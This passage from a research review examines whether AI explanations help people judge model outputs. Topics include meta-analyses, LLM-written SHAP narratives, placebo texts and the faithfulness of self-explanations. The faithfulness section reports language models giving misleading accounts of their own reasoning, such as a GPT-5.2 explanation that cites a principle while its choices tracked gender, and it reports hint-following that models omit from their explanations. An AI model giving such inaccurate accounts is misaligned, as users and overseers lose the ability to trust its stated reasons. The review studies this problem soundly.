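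Explanations can still affect decisions in particular studies, even though their average effect is near zero. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new study could lie anywhere between −0.59 (serious harm) and 0.74 (substantial benefit).

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in which people worked with AI, with or without explanations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers shift their attention from explanations to other factors, such as how to divide the work.

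Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's newer meta-analysis, in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers only generative AI, such as chatbots. They used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. The overall pattern was similar: people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. This time, the gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. However, this compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have used better models or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call the comparison exploratory. Unlike Haag's second comparison, it also doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the AI's output.

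### Whether the person can check the answer

One proposed reason for the mixed results is that explanations help when they let a person check the answer with less effort than solving the whole problem. Otherwise, people tend to treat the explanation as a reason to trust the model, and overreliance increases. Fok and Weld discuss this theme in *In search of verifiability* (2024).

An explanation that helps users check a model's reasoning may not help them check its answer. When a heat map marks an empty spot on a circuit board, a worker can compare the spot with the picture of a faultless product and see whether a component is missing. A SHAP chart can show a loan officer that debt lowered an applicant's score by 0.1625, but the officer can't tell from this whether the applicant would have repaid the loan.

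None of the experiments measured how easy it was to check an answer, so the second column of this table is a judgement made after the results were known.

| Experiment | Does the explanation make the answer easy to check? | Effect on handling of wrong outputs | Fits the account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory heat maps | Yes | People overruled more | Yes |
| X-ray heat maps | Partly | People overruled fewer | Partly |
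| Beer reviews and logic questions | No | Accuracy fell | Yes |
| Book reviews | No | Accuracy rose | No |
| Bees, similar photographs | No | People accepted more | Yes |
| Bees, concepts | No | Little change | Partly |
| Anchors | No | No significant change | Partly |
| Price model with visible weights | Yes, in principle | People corrected it less in three of four experiments | No |

The fraud analysts are not included because the published comparisons concern their overall performance. They did not benefit from explanations, which fits the first half of the account. Someone may have to phone the customer to find out whether a purchase is fraudulent, and a list of feature weights doesn't make that any quicker.

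A heat map gives radiologists a smaller area to search, but they still have to do the hard part and decide whether a faint shadow is a lesion. This could explain why they became more willing to agree with the model but no better at catching its mistakes. The factory workers had an easier judgment to make once they knew where to look.

The price model is the most serious problem for the account. Its weights made the mistake easy to find by showing that it added $350,000 for each bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment, but people still missed it. The warning about the odd layout did help, although it didn't explain how the model worked. An explanation therefore has to both make a check possible and direct people's attention to the evidence that would show the answer is wrong, whereas a table of weights directs their attention to the model's arithmetic.

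*Explanations are a Means to an End* estimates that, in two text tasks, most of the potential value of explanations lies in helping people use information in the text itself. Using that information ideally could raise accuracy by roughly 10% in one task and 15% in the other, compared with what people achieve from the prediction alone.

The book reviews point to the importance of what people can already do. Most participants judged these books correctly without help when the model got them wrong, so they needed no explanation to notice its mistakes. An experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows the same thing with the model's accuracy held constant. The model was right 73% of the time in two tasks:

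| Task | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who were good at recognising birds could apparently tell when to overrule the model, but people who could hardly spot fake reviews could not. If this is right, explanations are least likely to prevent overreliance among the users who most need the model's help.

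People can also learn to check a model by finding out afterwards whether it was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis. When people got explanations without this feedback, they and the model together did worse than the better of the two alone (effect size −0.31). When people got both, the pair tended to do better than either alone (0.30), though this estimate rests on only 24 results and its interval includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

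The link with feedback is promising, but none of the 74 studies varied feedback within an experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain it. Feedback is also not enough by itself. Bansal and colleagues told participants in their review task after each answer whether it was correct, and the explanations still didn't help.

Loan officers get little useful feedback on their decisions. An officer who wrongly approves an applicant may find out years later, when the borrower stops paying, but one who wrongly refuses an applicant will probably never know, because someone who gets no loan has no chance to repay it.

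## Explanations rewritten for the user

A refused loan applicant who can't read a SHAP chart may still understand a few sentences describing it. Language models can write these sentences in seconds and tailor them to the applicant, the loan officer or the data scientist. A lender that uses such explanations needs to know whether they match the SHAP values and whether readers learn anything from them.

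### Turning feature weights into sentences

A typical system first computes feature attributions, such as the refused applicant's SHAP values of 0.1875 for income and −0.1625 for debt, measured from the average score of 0.475.

ContextualSHAP, a software package by Dwiyanti and colleagues, lets the developer give features readable names, explain codes and units, describe the model's purpose, and choose a language and a type of reader. The package sends this information to OpenAI's GPT with a table of SHAP values, an image of the chart, and fixed instructions that define the chart's symbols and warn against treating a prediction as a diagnosis. GPT then writes the text. In a case study on liver disease, each request took about 15 seconds and cost about 1.7 cents.

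The last step is to check the text against the numbers. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes one approach, in which one language model writes about the SHAP values and another grades the result. *NEURON* (2026), which presents a clinical system, measures the share of the total SHAP weight that the text covers and reports 94%. In the loan example, ignoring signs, income accounts for 0.1875 of a total of 0.35, so a text that mentions only income covers 54%. But a text that mentions both features and wrongly claims that her debt raised her score would cover 100%, so the developer has to check the signs as well.

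Coverage also doesn't reveal claims the language model has added. In the liver case study, one patient's high level of the enzyme GGT raised the predicted risk by 0.20, and GPT wrote that the high level was "possibly due to alcohol use". That is reasonable general medical knowledge, but nothing in the patient's data concerned alcohol. The patient could easily mistake it for a finding from the predictive model.

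Even an accurate text can't contain more information about the model than the attributions it describes. Suppose GPT is used to tell the refused applicant how low debt would change her score. From the SHAP values alone, it might remove debt's contribution of −0.1625 and estimate a score of about 0.66. The loan model would actually give her 0.9, but the system would have to run that model again to get this number.

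### Different texts for different readers

The same SHAP values could lead to these texts, which are invented:

| Reader | Text |
|---|---|
| Data scientist | Baseline 0.475, income +0.1875, debt −0.1625, time at address 0, output 0.5, threshold 0.6 |
| Loan officer | Her steady income counted in her favour and her debt against her. She scored just above average, but below the level for approval. |
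| Applicant | Your steady income helped your application, but your debt counted against you. Your score was too low for a loan. |

All three are true, and the last is much easier to read than a waterfall chart. But the applicant can't learn from it that low debt alone would have got her the loan.

ContextualSHAP has two reader levels, general and expert. The expert level is for specialists in the subject, but it emphasises a critical assessment of data and methods. In Dhar and colleagues' classification of users, doctors and bankers know a lot about their subject and little about the technology, so many of them would struggle to make that assessment. A system that treats expertise as a single scale can easily give such readers the wrong text.

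ProfileXAI, by Corrales and colleagues, has profiles for machine-learning engineers, domain experts and non-technical users. It searches a collection of documents, such as medical articles, for passages relevant to the case and passes them to the language model. It also runs SHAP, LIME and anchors on each case and selects one by technical measures. This could confuse people who compare their results, because one applicant might get a list of weights and another a rule, even if both had asked the same question.

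There is little evidence that these profiles suit their readers. Corrales and colleagues report average satisfaction scores between 3.5 and 4.1 out of 5, but a language model filled in the questionnaires. Dwiyanti and colleagues asked real people to rate how well they understood the explanations, though only seven of them:

| | SHAP chart only | Chart and general text | Chart and ContextualSHAP text |
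|---|---|---|---|
| Five laypeople | 1.55 | 2.64 | 3.28 |
| Two doctors | 3.25 | 3.90 | 4.20 |

The laypeople gained more from the text, and some particularly liked reading it in their own language. The doctors wanted it shorter. The study had few participants and did not test what they had understood, so it can suggest how to design such texts but cannot show whether they work.

### Answering follow-up questions

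A fixed text can't answer every question a reader might have. The TalkToModel system lets people ask about a model in ordinary language, and it works from the model and its data rather than from a finished chart (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026, *Can AI Help Explain AI?*). If the refused applicant asked such a system what their score would be with low debt, it could run the loan model on the altered application and report 0.9, whereas a chatbot with only the SHAP values would have to guess.

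According to Corrales and colleagues, most clinicians and machine-learning professionals preferred TalkToModel to conventional dashboards. Truss and colleagues cite TalkToModel as evidence that conversational systems can also improve people's performance on tasks, which matters more than preference. But they note that these systems assume users know what to ask. An applicant who believes her income was the problem may ask only about income and get correct answers that don't help her.

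### Perceived understanding and trust

Truss and colleagues tested on 128 people whether adding text to charts makes a model seem easier to understand. Each participant went through seven charts twice, once with only a short description of the task and once with an added text by GPT-5.6 Sol. Half of the design put the round with the added text first. The charts covered subjects such as credit risk, bike rentals and faulty circuit boards, and included SHAP and LIME explanations, partial dependence plots and heat maps. After each chart, participants rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that they understood how the model worked and that they trusted its prediction.

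| | Chart only | Chart and text | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | 0.35 |
| Perceived trust | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.26 |

Both ratings rose for all seven charts, and people with the least exposure to explanation tools gained the most. Exposure was high overall, though, as 59% of the participants said they used such tools every week, which would be unusual among loan applicants. An earlier run with 63 other people and texts by the older GPT-4o produced gains of 0.43 and 0.30, so the newer language model didn't lead to visibly larger gains.

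Truss and colleagues did not measure actual understanding. Participants did not have to predict a model's output or find a value on a chart. The researchers acknowledge that a logical-sounding text could create an illusion of understanding, an illusion that Chromik and colleagues had already found with SHAP explanations. Trust rose along with perceived understanding, but that would also happen if both increases were unjustified.

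The researchers had instructed GPT to include any accuracy improvements reported in the original studies, so the text about the circuit-board heat map included how much such maps had improved factory workers' accuracy in Senoner and colleagues' experiment. This is a good reason to trust heat maps, but it doesn't explain how the model judged this particular board. The circuit-board heat map had the largest gain in perceived understanding, 0.53 points.

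Participants also spent only about 5% longer on pages with text, a difference that could be due to chance. The text may have saved them time interpreting the chart, or many of them may have skimmed the text. A control group that saw a chart with uninformative text would have helped separate these possibilities, but the study's control group saw no explanatory text.

### Placebo explanations

If a placebo explanation, which carries no information about the prediction, has the same effect as a real one, the effect can't come from the explanation's content. In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues similarly found that an empty justification could work on people much like a real one.

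Lukassen and colleagues studied texts about SHAP values, including a placebo text about a different week. Their model predicted a household's weekly electricity consumption, and two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, described its predictions in words. The same two language models then acted as judges in place of human readers, making 2,730 judgments in five experiments.

| What the judge had to do | Correct without text | Correct with text |
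|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the model's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same, in the placebo experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebo 45.8%) |
| Predict how the output changes when three features change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after seeing five earlier weeks, with or without texts | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a reliable prediction | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise an unreliable prediction | 30.0% | 15.0% |

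None of the differences in the first four rows is statistically significant, although the uncertainty ranges are wide enough to include a modest benefit. In the placebo experiment, the judges' confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.95 out of 5 with the real text and to 3.90 with the placebo. The increase for the placebo was borderline (p = 0.051), but the two texts did not differ significantly. In the other experiments, the text added little or nothing to confidence once the judges had the same numbers. The evidence that the mere presence of text raises confidence therefore comes mainly from one experiment.

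The last row is more worrying. The researchers altered the household's past consumption so that winter weeks looked unusually low and summer weeks unusually high. The model's predictions and SHAP values were based on these false figures, yet the texts presented both as sensible. The judges missed most of the unreliable predictions without a text, and even more with one. A lender could have a similar problem if someone entered an applicant's income incorrectly and a fluent text then explained the resulting score.

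### What the two studies leave open

The two studies together suggest that rewritten explanations make readers feel more certain without helping them judge the model better. But Truss and colleagues measured people's impressions, and Lukassen and colleagues measured the performance of language models, so neither study shows that the texts failed to improve readers' understanding.

The language models that acted as judges in Lukassen and colleagues' experiments also had less to gain from written explanations than human readers do. They nearly always received the SHAP values as numbers, which they can process without a chart, so the text mostly repeated information they already had. Someone who can't read SHAP values might learn much more from it. But Lukassen and colleagues suspect that fluent writing influences people even more than it influences language models.

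Language models are poor substitutes for people in tests of how well users can predict a model's answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had people and language models predict another model's yes-or-no answers. The two groups' predictions matched in only about 60% of cases, and random guessing would have matched in 50%.

Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2025) turned SHAP values into stories. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues report in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) that people who read these stories tended to do much better on objective questions about the model's reasoning than people who read the raw SHAP output. This is the best sign that rewriting can improve real understanding, though the stories did not change how often readers agreed with the model's decisions.

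Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to judge whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and three quarters also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made no significant difference to people's accuracy. People followed the predictions more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and they appeared to follow wrong predictions more often too. But GPT-4o was explaining its own predictions, not translating SHAP values from another model.

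An experiment could settle whether explanatory text helps people understand a model. One group would see only a SHAP chart, a second would see the chart with the text written for it, and a third would see the chart with text written for another case. All three groups would then predict the model's output for new cases. If the matching text improved predictions more than the mismatched text, the difference would be due to its content. If both texts raised confidence but neither improved predictions, people would only feel that they understood the model better.

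### Language models that explain their own answers

A developer can check GPT's description of a loan model's SHAP values against the values themselves. If a language model decides on an application and then explains its own decision, the explanation is more text from the same system, with no such values to check it against, so researchers have to test it against the model's behaviour.

One test plants a hint in the question, such as a cue that points to a wrong answer, and checks whether a model that follows the hint mentions it in its explanation. Newer models rarely follow such hints, so the test detects fewer and fewer unfaithful explanations, even if the models still produce them. Another test, in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), has the model change the input just enough to alter its own answer. The researchers then submit the changed input to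 see whether the answer changes. The change must be small because a model could otherwise pass trivially by rewriting an entire negative review.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) tests faithfulness by editing the explanation instead of the input. The model answers a question and writes a paragraph supporting its answer, then rewrites the paragraph to support a different answer. If the model gives that different answer when it receives the rewritten paragraph in a new session, the original explanation counts as faithful. But a model that follows whatever paragraph it receives would pass, even if its first answer had nothing to do with the reasons it gave.

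The broadest results come from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They use a simulation test in which an observer sees one answer and predicts the model's answer to a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. Their measure is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 75% to 80%, it provides 20% of the possible improvement. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The explanations provided 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. The average gain was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas.

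Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every observer made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve, so it spared the women both times.

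Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. The original explanations were consistently more useful, which suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. However, the difference was small:

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
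| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

A model that had not made the decision therefore provided about nine tenths of the benefit. A sensible reason for an answer helps an observer predict similar answers, regardless of who or what wrote the reason. An applicant shouldn't assume that the reasons a lender's chatbot gives describe how it reached the decision.

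The observers were again language models, and people may learn much less from explanations. In Hong and Roth's experiment, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to general-knowledge questions, with and without its explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4% and their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. For language-model judges, the explanations raised accuracy by 15 to 32 points on average. The human sample is small and GPT-4 is an old model, but the gap is a strong reason not to apply Mayne and colleagues' percentages to people.

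Participants' comments show that the explanations helped when GPT-4 named a criterion that also applied to the next question, but participants had to guess when that question changed a condition the explanation didn't mention. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and from this a participant wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

### Exploration, training and human interpreters

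Rewriting an explanation is only one way to help people who can't use it. There seem to be no direct comparisons with the alternatives, so the choice depends on what each method can do for a particular user.

A lender could let people change a feature and watch how the model's score responds. This gives exact answers about the cases they try, but it takes time and depends on them trying useful ones. It also needs careful design. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) tested interactive explanations of a language model on 18 computer science students, who rated a heat map as the hardest part to use. Students with more experience scored somewhat higher on comprehension questions, but the link was not statistically significant. The researchers take this as a sign that the tool helps beginners catch up, but a study of 18 students could easily miss a real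 advantage for the experienced ones.

Training makes sense for loan officers, who could use it every day, but hardly for someone who applies for one loan. In Truss and colleagues' study, people who often used explanation tools rated their own understanding higher and gained less from the text. Experience may therefore partly replace a written explanation. But these were self-ratings, and Ehsan and colleagues found that people with an AI background also put unwarranted faith in unexplained numbers. Training would have to cover a method's limits, such as the effect of the baseline on SHAP values, and include a test on new cases.

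A human expert can ask what the user wants to know before explaining anything. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes how, without this conversation, engineers hand over a ranked list of features and believe they have explained the model. The people who have to decide want to know what a feasible change would do and whether the data are reliable in all conditions. The paper proposes a language-model agent as a go-between, with access to the model's outputs and to information about its data, training and quality.

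A knowledgeable loan officer could do more for the refused applicant than such an agent if the lender let her. She could check whether the debt on file is correct, rerun the model with low debt, and correct the decision if the record is wrong. She would need access to the model and enough training to interpret it correctly, and her time costs far more than 1.7 cents. But where the GDPR gives an applicant the right to human intervention, the lender needs someone who can do this work anyway.
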